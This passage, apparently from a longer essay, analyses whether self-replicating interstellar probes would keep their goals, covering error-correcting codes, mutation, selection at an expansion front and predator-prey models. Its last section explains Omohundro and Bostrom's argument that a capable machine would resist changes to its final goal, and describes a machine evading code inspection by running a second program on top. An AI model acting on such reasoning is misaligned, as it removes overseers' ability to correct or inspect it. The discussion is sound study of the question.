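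| Function lost per generation | Generations before breakdown | Distance reached (light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 |

At a loss of 0.01 per cent, even a decaying line could cross the Galaxy before it failed. The model also assumes decay from the outset, since any q below 1 eventually leads to breakdown. Kowald acknowledges this and agrees that engineers could in principle build a stable probe, just as cells reproduce without collapsing. His case therefore rests on a separate argument that nobody would want to build one.

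### Whether builders would settle for a probe that fails

That argument has two premises: living things have finite lifespans, and civilizations have limited resources to divide among their projects. Kowald thinks both hold for every civilization.

Kowald expects probes to grow out of mining and construction machines. Once a machine can build telescopes and power stations at another star, it needs only the right blueprints to build a copy of itself. The first few generations therefore take little extra effort and are useful. Later ones are less useful, because distant stars pose less of a military threat, each new system adds fewer discoveries, and the results take longer to arrive. Reaching a star 200 light-years away would take 40,000 years even if nothing went wrong. The longest-lived animals live for 100 to 200 years, and Kowald estimates that people who never aged would live for about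 1,000 before an accident or disease killed them. He guesses that members of any intelligent species would live for a few millennia at most.

Such builders would want their probes to copy themselves quickly. A very sloppy factory can't finish a copy at all, and a slightly better one works slowly because its own equipment is poor. A very strict factory is also slow, because it rejects more parts and must build more inspection machines. The fastest factory lies between these extremes. Kowald argues that it must be less accurate than a stable line requires, because accuracy slightly below the stable level would allow simpler machines and fewer checks. Builders might accept slower copying in exchange for somewhat more accuracy, to reach more stars, but they would stop short of stability.

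The weak point in Kowald's argument is where he places the fastest design. He draws the curve without numbers, and he says himself that inaccurate equipment slows a factory down. If that slowdown were still large at the accuracy needed for stability, even greater accuracy would save time, and the fastest probe would also be a stable one. Whether this is so depends on the details of factories that nobody has built.

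In his example, the first three hops take about 3,100 years, and a stable probe would keep up if each copying took 530 years instead of 500. Over ten hops, which take 11,600 years, each copying could take 660 years and the stable probe would still break even. A builder who cared only about the next three millennia should therefore choose the stable design if it made copying 5 per cent slower, but would do better with the decaying one if stability made copying 20 per cent slower. These figures assume the 5 per cent loss of function, and a probe that decayed more slowly would be harder to beat.

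Probe builders might also start with machines that already copy themselves reliably. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe a plan for self-replicating machines on the Moon that would produce about two million units in 13 generations. If each generation lost 5 per cent of its function, the last would work only about half as well as the first. A company that relied on such machines would have good reason to fix copying errors long before anyone adapted the machines for interstellar flight.

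Kowald's argument has to hold for nearly all builders, not just most, because one stable line of probes could fill the Galaxy however many others had failed. A civilization of long-lived machines might not share his time limit, and neither might a religious order that wanted a permanent monument. He gives a good reason to expect some lines to be short-lived, but a much weaker reason to expect that all of them would be.

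### Voting on the blueprint

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies to Kowald that several layers of error-correcting code would prevent copying errors from building up to a catastrophic level. Such codes store extra information that lets a computer detect and correct errors. He and Eiben had proposed them for machines on the Moon, along with two kill switches that work by withholding supplies. Nobody could withhold supplies from a machine at another star, and Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, concludes that only the codes would suit an interstellar probe.

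Simple arithmetic supports him on the blueprint. Suppose a blueprint has 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time it is copied. A probe that stores one copy would pass on about a million wrong bits each time. Now suppose the probe stores several copies, errors strike them independently, and the factory takes the majority value of each bit. With three copies, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies are wrong in the same place. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², and about 3 of the 10¹² bits will be wrong. With five copies, at least three must be wrong in the same place, and with seven, at least four.

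| Stored copies | Chance that a bit comes out wrong | Wrong bits per copying | Altered blueprints in 10¹¹ copyings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | practically all |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 | about 95% |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | about a million |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about four |

The last column covers roughly one copying for every star in the Galaxy. With five copies, a single line has about a 10 per cent chance of picking up any error in 10,000 copyings, but filling the Galaxy would still produce about a million altered blueprints. With seven copies, that number falls to about four. What the altered probes did next would depend on mutation and selection.

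Voting also changes Eigen's condition. With three copies, uL is 3, so the correct version would need to leave more than 20 times as many offspring as its rivals to persist. With five copies, an advantage of 0.001% is enough.

The results are sensitive to the original error rate. If one bit in 100,000 were wrong instead of one in a million, about 35,000 of 10¹¹ copyings would produce an altered blueprint, even with seven stored copies. A probe would therefore have to compare and repair its copies regularly, including during flight, to keep errors from building up between comparisons.

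Ellery and Eiben point out that storing whole copies is an inefficient way to protect data. A Reed–Solomon code, which spacecraft already use, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols per block. This takes 14 per cent more memory, whereas seven copies take 600 per cent more. With the same independent errors and eight-bit symbols, the chance that any block in the blueprint has more errors than the code can correct is roughly 10⁻⁵² per copying. A comment under the LessWrong post *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* similarly argues that deeper codes add very little overhead and would probably prevent any error before the end of the universe.

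Ellery and Eiben are more cautious. They describe one wrong bit in 10¹⁵ as a desirable rate for a lunar population of at most a million machines. That rate would be too high for a blueprint of 10¹² bits that had to cross the Galaxy, which would pick up about ten errors in 10,000 copyings. Nesting error-correcting codes can lower the rate, but it takes more memory. Ellery and Eiben allow that this may only slow evolution, since a large enough population will eventually produce a copying error.

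### What a vote can't catch

A figure like 10⁻⁵² shows only that independent bit flips would no longer be the main danger. It is not a realistic estimate of how often a blueprint would change, because the calculation leaves out faults that affect several copies at once, and these can easily cause most of the errors. If one error in a billion struck the same bit in every stored copy, the majority would be wrong at that bit, however many copies there were. A blueprint of 10¹² bits would pick up an average of 0.001 wrong bits per copying in this way, about 30 million times as many as independent errors would cause with seven copies.

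Shared faults could come from a flaw in the design of the memory, or from a factory that filled all its stores from one damaged original. Freitas's buried backups and cross-checks would prevent some of these. Using different designs also makes shared faults less likely. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an article on a personal website, describes how the Space Shuttle had four computers that checked one another and a fifth with independently developed software. The fifth might not have a programming mistake that the other four shared. A probe could also use different designs for its memories and copying programs, but its factory would then have to make more kinds of part.

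The machinery that counts the votes can also fail. Adding a second machine to check the first only raises the question of what checks the second. Von Neumann dealt with this in a 1956 paper on building reliable systems from unreliable components. He used bundles of voters, so that no single voter was essential, and applied the method repeatedly. If one round of voting turns an error rate ε into cε², where c is a constant, then k rounds give

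ε_k = (1/c) × (cε)^(2^k).

With c = 3 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the first round gives 3 × 10⁻¹² and the second 2.7 × 10⁻²³, so the chain of checkers can stop after a few rounds. But this works only if cε starts below 1, since above 1 each round increases the error rate. It also assumes that failures are independent, which isn't always true of real hardware. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 analysis of reprogrammable chips by Sterpone and Violante. They found that up to 13 per cent of radiation faults could escape triple voting, because the radiation altered the memory that defined the voting circuits.

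A probe could refuse to reproduce if its blueprint failed a check. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a checksum, a number calculated from the whole blueprint. If the number is wrong, construction stops or the machine marks itself for disposal. This would end most altered lines before they could spread, provided that the checking program still worked. The builders would lose some probes to keep the rest faithful. That loss would be acceptable when only a few blueprints in 10¹¹ go wrong, but not with three stored copies, because about 95 per cent of all copyings would then fail the check.

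None of this detects a defect that isn't in the blueprint. The same book quotes Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that cause others to misfold in the same way. A machine can inherit such a defect from the tools that build it, even if every stored bit is correct. The defect would spread most easily if the arm still worked well enough to build others.

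### Keeping the tools accurate

Error-correcting codes therefore solve Eigen's problem but do little about Kowald's. Ellery addresses the tools in only one sentence, suggesting that precision measurement and calibration may maintain manufacturing quality over generations. His only source for this is a popular history of precision engineering.

The suggestion is still a good one, because a factory that measures each part and reworks it until the measurement is right doesn't have to pass on the full error of its tools. This is how b falls below 1 in the toy calculation above. Machinists can make a flat surface without a flat one to copy by grinding three plates against one another in alternating pairs, because only flat plates will all fit each other. A probe could also recalibrate its instruments using constants of nature, which are the same at every star, instead of relying on its parent's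 instruments. The International System of Units has been defined this way since 2019, with the metre based on the speed of light and the second on a frequency of the caesium atom.

A probe would still have to build the instruments. Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, doubts that it could do this from raw rock. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) argues that mining local material and building a copy is the hardest part of the scheme, though it usually gets a single sentence. He says little about the blueprint.

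The difficulties start with concentrating the ore. On Earth this relies on gravity, water and air, which an asteroid can't readily supply. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might replace them, but nobody has shown that either works on an industrial scale in microgravity, and both perform poorly on fine, clinging dust. The factory then needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop in terms of actual processes. He also objects to designs that make 90 to 96 per cent of their own parts and import the rest, because the missing few per cent are the hardest to make. They include semiconductors, sensors and precision bearings, and also simple items such as wire insulation, which on Earth is nearly always made from organic polymers.

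If Marinko is right, most probes would fail at the first copy, so no line would form. His list also bears on Kowald's argument, because a factory needs sensors and precision bearings to measure its own work. These parts would stop errors from building up, but they are among the hardest to make from local rock, so a line that could barely copy itself might lack the equipment to stay stable.

Readers of his article suggested that magnets could collect metallic iron and nickel, a rotating plant could supply artificial gravity, and a factory could make plastics from the organic material that makes up several per cent of some asteroids. These suggestions make a shortage of raw materials look less serious, but they fall short of the complete flowsheet Marinko asked for, which would account for every input and waste product.

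Ellery and Eiben list the chemical reactions that would turn lunar minerals into metals, glass, ceramics and silicone plastics. They avoid chip factories by using vacuum tubes and magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a small ring of ferrite. Their scheme still needs salt from Earth, and when they wrote, they had not yet 3D printed a working vacuum tube. Core memory would also make redundant copies of the blueprint heavy. Seven copies of a 10¹²-bit blueprint would take seven trillion rings, and if each weighed a milligram, the memory would weigh 7,000 tonnes, about 16 times as much as Freitas's entire seed. A Reed–Solomon code would reduce that to about 1,100 tonnes, so such a probe would need a much shorter blueprint as well as an efficient code.

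Marinko's last worry is ageing in flight. Engineers have only about 50 years of experience with machines in deep space, mostly from the Voyager probes, while he expects voyages of tens of thousands of years. Over such times radiation damages materials, atoms migrate through solder joints, and thin metal whiskers grow between contacts. The repair systems deteriorate too. But how long a probe must last depends on its speed. Freitas's REPRO would cover 10 light-years in about 83 years, not far beyond what Voyager has already survived. The slower probes in Kowald's model would have to last 500 years per flight.

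The factory might be a harder test than the flight. Kowald treats each stop as one generation, but Freitas's seed has to double in size almost ten times before it starts on a starship. If each doubling counts as one generation of tools, a line that makes 10,000 hops copies its blueprint 10,000 times but goes through nearly 100,000 generations of tools. On Kowald's formula, the line could reach the far side only if its tools lost no more than about 0.0023 per cent of their function per generation. Starting with better tools would hardly be enough to meet that standard, so the factory would have to measure and correct its tools in every generation, with instruments it had made itself.

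## Mutation and selection: would the machines evolve into expanders?

Even if probes settled every blueprint by majority vote among seven stored copies, they would produce about four altered blueprints in total while filling the Galaxy. Most random changes to a working machine make it worse or stop it. But a change might remove the instruction to stop after building one starship, and a probe with that change would leave more descendants than its neighbours. If such changes built up, machines that began with an odd goal could end up doing nothing but multiplying, as the futurist Alexey Turchin expects of machines that outlive their builders.

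### What selection needs

Selection can favour one probe over another only if they differ in a way that passes from parent to copy, leaves the copy able to reproduce, and changes how many copies it makes. A scratch on the hull doesn't pass to the next generation. A blueprint error that ruins the furnaces does, but the copy then has no descendants. A blueprint error that changes the colour of the roller coaster can last for millions of years without helping the lineage reach any more stars.

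Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, makes this precise with Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology:

change in the average of z = cov(w, z).

Here z is any inherited characteristic, and w is the number of copies a machine leaves, relative to the average. Suppose that 1 per cent of probes have lost a brake on reproduction and leave three copies each, while the rest leave two. In the next generation 1.5 per cent lack the brake, and after 12 generations more than half lack it. But if every probe has the brake, z doesn't vary and the covariance is zero, so the average doesn't change, however hard the probes compete.

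Some biologists link copying and evolution more tightly. *The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* calls evolution "a simple and necessary consequence of error-prone replication". Evolution in this sense includes random drift, in which changes spread by luck. Drift could change the machines' goal from building an amusement park to some other pointless project without making them any better at spreading, so a line of machines could lose its original goal and never become an expander.

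Builders who are still around can also influence selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about advanced AI, points out that people can favour traits such as docility when they choose which machines to copy, and contrasts this with machines that go "feral" and reproduce without supervision. Robots that outlast their builders would be feral in this sense, so only their design would limit how selection could change them.

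### The fear of runaway probes

Carl Sagan and William Newman warned of runaway probes in their 1983 reply to Tipler. According to Wiley's summary of their argument in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), a wise civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the machines to wipe out their makers, or to escape every limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes.

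Wiley thinks engineers could prevent this. He repeats Tipler's point that designers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, and could build in restrictions that keep any mutated probe from ever working. A simple checksum might be enough. He also points to computer memory, which leaks charge and has to refresh every bit thousands of times a second, yet undetected, uncorrected errors are rare.

Wiley compares probes with cells. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. Wiley argues that even if engineers did no better than biology, the risk of a "cancer" among all the Galaxy's probes would be about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk. If two people in five develop cancer, the risk for the probes is about four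 in a million.

This comparison understates the risk from the probes. It assumes that copying a whole factory is no more likely to go wrong than dividing one cell. It also ignores the immune system that surrounds a misbehaving cell, while the nearest machine that could inspect a probe may be 10 light-years away. A runaway probe could also keep multiplying as long as it had stars to reach, whereas a tumour dies with its host.

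Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice if its offspring were dangerously abnormal. If nobody can imagine a cancer of this kind among brilliant and wise human explorers, he says, nobody should expect it among probes. But a parent judges its offspring by its own standards, and if those have changed, it may approve of the change. Human explorers wouldn't reliably keep the same goals either. Later in the same paper, Wiley calls it absurd to assume that colonies will keep the same attitude to expansion forever.

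### Could a replicator stay the same for ever?

Yudkowsky's argument is about microscopic machines, but much of it applies to probes. He discusses a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt a machine's instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. Evolution works through small changes that leave everything else intact, and encryption would make nearly every small change fatal.

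That leaves prion-like defects in the tools, but Yudkowsky doubts they would help the machines reproduce much faster. In his example, a lucky defect lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The defective machines would need about 100 million generations to double their numbers relative to the others.

He adds that machines confined to one planet would soon run out of material. Selection would then almost stop, since it needs steady deaths to make room for new machines. Probes are less protected from selection, because a line goes through about 10,000 generations in crossing the Galaxy. Yudkowsky says a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. A line crossing the Galaxy would have time for 13 such changes in succession, so only a shortage of inherited differences could protect it.

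A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's post objects that a disaster need not take many steps. The reader imagines machines that replicate until a separate circuit shuts them off. Even if evolution never built anything new and complicated in them, one mutation that broke the circuit could start runaway replication.

To estimate roughly how likely this would be in a probe, suppose its blueprint has 10¹² bits, a million of which describe the brake on reproduction. A random error then has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting those bits. If every such error disabled the brake and no checksum caught it, four altered blueprints would give about four chances in a million of a runaway somewhere in the Galaxy. Five stored copies would let through about a million altered blueprints, enough to produce about one runaway. A second brake, described elsewhere in the blueprint, would make even that unlikely,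 because a probe would have to lose both. Faults that struck every stored copy at once would raise all these figures.

The case against an unchanging replicator is that all living things mutate, even though more accurate copying seems possible in principle. One explanation is that a replicator contains smaller replicators that can spread at the expense of the rest, as a stretch of DNA can within a genome, and this keeps changing the whole. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson argue in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* that parasites are bound to appear in simple systems of replicators, because a population without them is unstable.

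Something similar could happen inside a probe's factory. Freitas's seed multiplies its machines for 500 years before it builds a starship. If a fault made a robot build too many of its own kind, that kind would become more common during that time, and so would software that got itself installed more often than it should. A central computer that counted the machines could catch the robots, but it might not catch software running on the computer itself.

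Still, the lack of natural examples is weak evidence about designed machines. A cell that halves an already tiny error rate gains almost nothing in its next few generations, so selection does little to make it more accurate. But an engineer can include six spare copies of a blueprint to prevent an error that might otherwise happen once in a million years. A line of probes that never changes can't evolve solutions to problems its builders failed to foresee, so it would have to survive with the abilities to repair and learn that its original design gave it.

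### Selection at the expansion front

Differences between machines matter most at the expansion front, where a small advantage in speed decides who gets the next star. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) uses economic theory to work out what kind of colonist would be at the front after a wave of settlement had travelled a long way. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can come to differ, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that an empty star goes to whoever lands first.

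In the model, a colony grows for a time and then launches "seeds" towards other stars. The time from one landing to the next is

T = s + δ + x/v,

where s is how long the colony waits before launching, δ is how long a seed takes to stop, x is the distance it flies and v is its speed. The line advances at an average speed of x/T. Suppose that one colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which ten will survive to found colonies. A rival could leave as soon as it had 100 seeds, expect one to survive, and get to the next stars sooner. Its descendants would pull ahead. This goes on until no strategy can both advance any faster and replace its own losses. At that point, on average, only one seed from each colony survives. The colonists at the front are the ones whose behaviour gives the highest sustainable x/T, whatever their ancestors cared about.

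These expanders would probably not build Dyson spheres. Hanson suggests that projects large enough to collect most of a star's light take too long to pay off for colonists in a race. Colonists at the front would use up the resources that support fast growth and leave most of the starlight and other matter alone, and those who fell behind would hurry to catch up. Such selection could therefore eliminate an odd goal without leading to any Dyson spheres.

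The argument needs colonists who differ, so it doesn't apply to a line of exact copies, which has no faster variant to pull ahead. Hanson (2008) later made the result depend on how strongly the settlers coordinate, and machines that all obey the same rule are about as well coordinated as settlers could be. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to work in, whereas long-range settlement takes only a few.

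### Five extra years at every star

Suppose two lines of probes make hops of 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 100 years. One line builds for 50 years at each stop, so it crosses 100,000 light-years in 10,000 hops of 150 years, or 1.5 million years. The other line also builds an amusement park at every star, which extends each stop to 55 years and the whole crossing to 1.55 million years.

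The effect of the delay depends on where and when the lines start. If the slower park-builders leave 50,000 years before their rivals, both lines reach the far side together. If both leave at the same time from opposite ends of the Galaxy, the park-builders have covered 49.2 per cent of the distance between the starting points when the lines meet, almost as much as their rivals.

The slower line does far worse if both lines start from the same place at the same time. After 31 hops the faster line is a full hop ahead, and it can also spread sideways into the other's path. Suppose the stars evenly fill a flat disc, and each line holds half of the front when it is 100 light-years from the centre. Each time the front's radius grows by a factor of 2.7, the faster line gains about 15 degrees of the circle at each edge of its territory. By about 42,000 light-years it holds the whole front, and the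 slower line can't expand any further. In a disc 50,000 light-years in radius, the slower line ends up with about 3 per cent of the stars, which is still enough for three billion amusement parks if the disc holds 100 billion stars.

A faster variant that arises by mutation along the way has less time to spread. If a single mutation that saves five years at each stop appears on the front of a park-building line 10,000 light-years out, the faster machines will hold about 13 per cent of the front by the time the probes reach the rim at 50,000 light-years. The slower machines would therefore still hold most of the Galaxy. A faster variant would need a larger advantage, an earlier start or many separate mutations to displace them from the front.

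None of this removes the slower line from stars it already holds. In Hanson's model, the first seed to land gets the star, and he leaves out differences in how hard a star is to defend. If occupied stars are easy to defend, the slower line just ends up with fewer of them. But if newcomers can take them by force, its three billion scattered parks might not last long against a line that holds everything else.

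Selection could also continue behind the front as factories failed and left their stars vacant. Suppose a factory rebuilds itself every 5,000 years, and another line takes its star whenever a rebuild fails. If one rebuild in 1,000 failed, the park-builders would hold each star for five million years on average. To hold it for a billion years, they could fail only about once in 200,000 rebuilds. A line that stopped launching probes, even to replace its own failed factories, would slowly lose its stars to lines that kept launching them.

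Hanson also suggests that slower waves could follow the fastest one and use resources that grew too slowly for it to exploit. He regards his neglect of these slower waves as perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. Patient machines with an odd goal could live on those leftover resources.

The odd goal also need not delay expansion at the front. A factory could launch its next probe after 50 years and build the amusement park afterwards. The line would then travel as fast as its rival, so selection for speed would not remove the park.

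### Probes that prey on probes

A mutated probe might find it easier to take apart another probe than to mine ore. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could stop a civilization's probes from filling the Galaxy. Wiley replies that the predators would have trouble catching the original probes, which fly outwards at top speed and stop only to reproduce. The predators would have to stop to reproduce too. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) endorses this reply, noting that both kinds of probe would have the same maximum speed.

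According to Wiley, a predator that arose east of the homeworld could not catch the probes heading west before they reached the edge of the Galaxy. It might cast a "shadow", a region beyond it that the original probes never reached. Enough separate mutations all around the homeworld could confine the probes completely, but he thinks accurate copying would make that many mutations unlikely.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations such as foxes and rabbits. For R prey probes and P predators at one star, his equations are

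dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP + arrivals − departures

dP/dt = b_P RP − d_P P + arrivals − departures.

Prey multiply at a rate b_R until they approach K, the most the star can support, and predators kill them at a rate that depends on d_R. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate that depends on b_P, and die at a rate d_P. With populations in thousands and time in millions of years, Forgan set b_R to 0.6, d_R to 1.333, b_P and d_P to 1, and K to 20.

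At a single star with no limit K, the two populations rise and fall every 8.6 million years, but adding the limit makes the swings die away. Setting both equations to zero and ignoring travel gives a steady state of 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. The predators therefore hold the prey to 5 per cent of the 20,000 the star could support, but don't wipe them out.

Forgan then linked 500 stars, between roughly 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the Galactic centre, into a network. When every star had the same settings and probes moved between them fairly often, the network settled down in the same way. When he cut the outflow parameter to a millionth of its earlier value, the network took 200 to 400 million years to reach much the same totals. Varying the prey's growth rate from star to star kept the populations rising and falling, with a main period of 8.77 million years. Varying K did the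 same, but with no clear period. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, and he concluded that predators can't explain why nobody has seen any probes.

This conclusion depends on numbers nobody has measured. In the steady state, the number of prey is the predators' death rate divided by b_P. If predators found and ate prey a thousand times as readily, making b_P and d_R both a thousand times as large, each star would have about one prey probe and less than one predator. Real probes come in whole numbers, and populations that small could easily die out. Forgan's model also assumes that predators starve without prey.

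Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, change that assumption. A fox can't live on grass, but a predatory probe might still be able to mine asteroids. For x original probes and y predators, they write

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The new term Ay is the predators' growth from raw material, and Bx is the rate at which original probes mutate into predators. In the main example, α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, and both populations start at 300.

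The original probes die out. Their numbers fall whenever there are more than (α − B)/β predators, which is 1.98 in the model's units. Predators that can mine for themselves stay above that level because they keep multiplying even when there is no prey left. The original probes still die out with B set to zero, so a single mutation would be enough. The total number of probes still grows exponentially, and Chen and colleagues conclude that mutation explains the absence of probes even less well than Forgan thought.

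Their result suggests that the original design might not last, but it doesn't show that the original goal would disappear. Neither model includes anything the probes do besides eating and reproducing. A mutation that stopped a probe from recognizing its relatives might leave the rest of its blueprint unchanged, and its descendants could eat the older machines and still run amusement parks.

Chen and colleagues also consider how to keep predators from appearing. Engineers should design a probe to recognize slightly altered relatives as "self", so that it doesn't treat them as raw material. They could also add a kill code to disable any new probe that had changed by more than a set amount. Cells similarly destroy themselves when they can't repair damage to their DNA.

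Chen and colleagues advise against the kill code. It would link the system that recognizes relatives to the system that gathers resources, so one mutation would be more likely to affect both. Such a mutation might produce a predator that fed only on the original probes. A would then be zero in the equations, and the population would cycle or settle at a fixed level instead of growing exponentially. They would rather keep the two systems separate and let any predators replace the originals.

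That advice suits someone who wants as many probes as possible and doesn't mind which kind. A builder who wanted to preserve a particular goal might accept a smaller population, or even the loss of the whole line, to avoid replacement by mutants. Neither model includes an estimate of how often predatory mutations would occur, and the equations apply only once one has.

### What replicators have done in experiments

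In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues reported an experiment with RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. They put the RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and chemical building blocks, then repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA grew shorter and copied faster over 74 transfers, until it had lost all three original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes.

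*Viruses and Evolution* reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 letters to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives 3,300 and 470. By either account, it lost more than 85 per cent of its length. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 review, reports that the final version was 15 times as fast as its ancestor.

Of the experiments, this one gives the most reason to worry that probes would lose an odd goal. The lost genes had been useful to a virus in the wild but did nothing for RNA in a test tube, just as an amusement park does nothing to help a probe reproduce. However, *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA didn't copy itself. The experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it, so the RNA could lose almost everything else. A probe couldn't lose as much, because its blueprint has to include its whole factory.

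A shorter blueprint would also save a probe very little time. Spiegelman's RNA only had to be copied to reproduce, but a probe that copied a 125-gigabyte blueprint at one megabyte a second would finish in about a day and a half and then spend decades building. Deleting the plans for the park would help the probe reproduce only if it had been building the park before launching its next probe. The deletion would also have to get past the checks on the blueprint, and the RNA had no such checks.

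Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs copied themselves in shared computer memory while the system flipped bits at random. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Soon there were parasites of 45 instructions that had lost their copying routine and used their neighbours' instead. Then programs evolved that resisted the parasites, and some complete replicators eventually shrank to 22 instructions.

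Tierra shows that software can evolve parasites without anyone designing them, but Ray built it to help programs survive mutation. Random changes usually crash ordinary programs, so he wrote a small instruction language in which altered programs would often still run. Builders who wanted a goal to last would instead make altered programs fail, and Yudkowsky's encrypted instructions are an extreme example. Tierra is therefore a better guide to what might happen to the ordinary software inside a factory than to a well-protected blueprint.

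Slower copiers can beat faster ones, even among replicators that mutate freely. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for space. From each of 40 ancestors they bred two populations in identical conditions, except that one mutated at four times the rate of the other. They chose 12 of these pairs for contests between the slower and faster copiers. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, the slower copiers, which had adapted to frequent mutations, won once the mutation rate was high enough.

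The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". The two-type model of Bull and colleagues predicts the same outcome when errors are common. Caltech explains it by picturing the fast copier on a high, narrow peak and the slow copier on a lower, broader one, where most mutations leave it nearly as good as before.

Error-correcting codes would make changes to a probe's blueprint so rare that this effect would hardly matter there. It could matter for worn tools and faulty parts, which the codes don't catch. Suppose each probe tries to leave two copies, and the 55-year builder spends its extra five years inspecting its work instead of on a park. If it never spoils a copy, and both builders still have room to grow, it will multiply faster than a 50-year builder that spoils more than about 2.2 per cent of its copies, so selection would favour the slower machine.

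## What keeps a machine's goal fixed

A probe that inspects its work carefully can pass on an accurate blueprint, including the part that describes its goal. For the goal to stay fixed, the probe must also leave it unchanged while it runs. Any machine that can build a new probe has the equipment to rewrite its own instructions, and over millions of years it will have many chances to do so.

Goal lock-in means that a machine's final goal will not change. This can happen because the machine can't change the goal, because it chooses not to, or because other machines change it back. Even a very simple machine can be unable to change its goal. To choose to keep its goal, a machine must be able to plan and to foresee its own future behaviour. Restoring another machine's goal may require only a circuit that compares bits, or it may require a mind that can judge whether another mind has departed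 from its goal.

### A program the machine can't rewrite

Freitas's factory carries out a fixed sequence of jobs and doesn't represent its mission as something it could reconsider, so no argument or discovery could change that mission.

Engineers could make a machine's goal harder to change by storing its program in memory that the running machine cannot alter. However, a machine that copies itself needs a device that writes the same program into its offspring's memory. The program is protected only if none of the machine's decisions can affect what that device writes. A factory that copies its blueprint without interpreting it meets this condition, but one that adjusts its offspring's design to suit local ores might not.

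Omohundro's doubts about restraining a capable machine apply here too. Such a machine could leave its original code untouched and make all its changes in a second program running on top. An inspector checking the original code would find no changes. Barriers therefore suit machines too limited to look for a way round them.

Such machines may also be too limited to survive. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that most AIs with harmful goals may be unstable. Most of the unstable ones would crash or achieve nothing, but a few might become powerful and then destroy themselves and the civilization that built them. Raiden thinks this could explain why nobody sees aliens or the work of their machines in the sky. Turchin replies in a comment that an AI could launch non-evolving probes before it crashed, and that these would be safe from philosophical crises and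 keep spreading. Raiden answers that any probe able to colonize the universe would need enough intelligence to risk the same breakdown as the AI that launched it.

The disagreement is about how much intelligence a probe needs, and neither side offers evidence on that. Freitas's design suggests that a fixed sequence could do a great deal, but the design has never been built. A machine that met a problem outside its routine would keep its goal but still fail, for instance by continuing to send diggers into an exhausted seam.

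### A machine that guards its own goal

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a capable planner would protect its goal without any lock. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. The machine has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It judges each possible action by how well the action serves the goal it has now.
3. It can foresee that its future self will act on whatever goal it has then.
4. A future self with a different goal would usually do less for the present one.
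5. So the machine has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, unless a change brings some compensating benefit.

Omohundro's example is a machine that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might turn it into one that burns them. The machine that decides whether to allow the change still loves books, so it judges the result to be terrible, even though the book-burner might be a great success by its own standards.

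Suppose that U is the machine's present goal and V is the alternative. If its future self would be equally capable either way, then

E[U | future self pursues U] ≥ E[U | future self pursues V],

because a machine that chooses plans for the sake of U will do at least as well by U as one that chooses them for the sake of V. The two sides are equal if both goals call for the same actions. If adopting V made the machine more capable, or made others treat it better, the inequality could reverse.

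Most of the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom list work this way. A machine whose goals others can inspect might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it, or of taking revenge so that they would not attack it. It might also delete part of its goal if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. Bostrom adds that a machine might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

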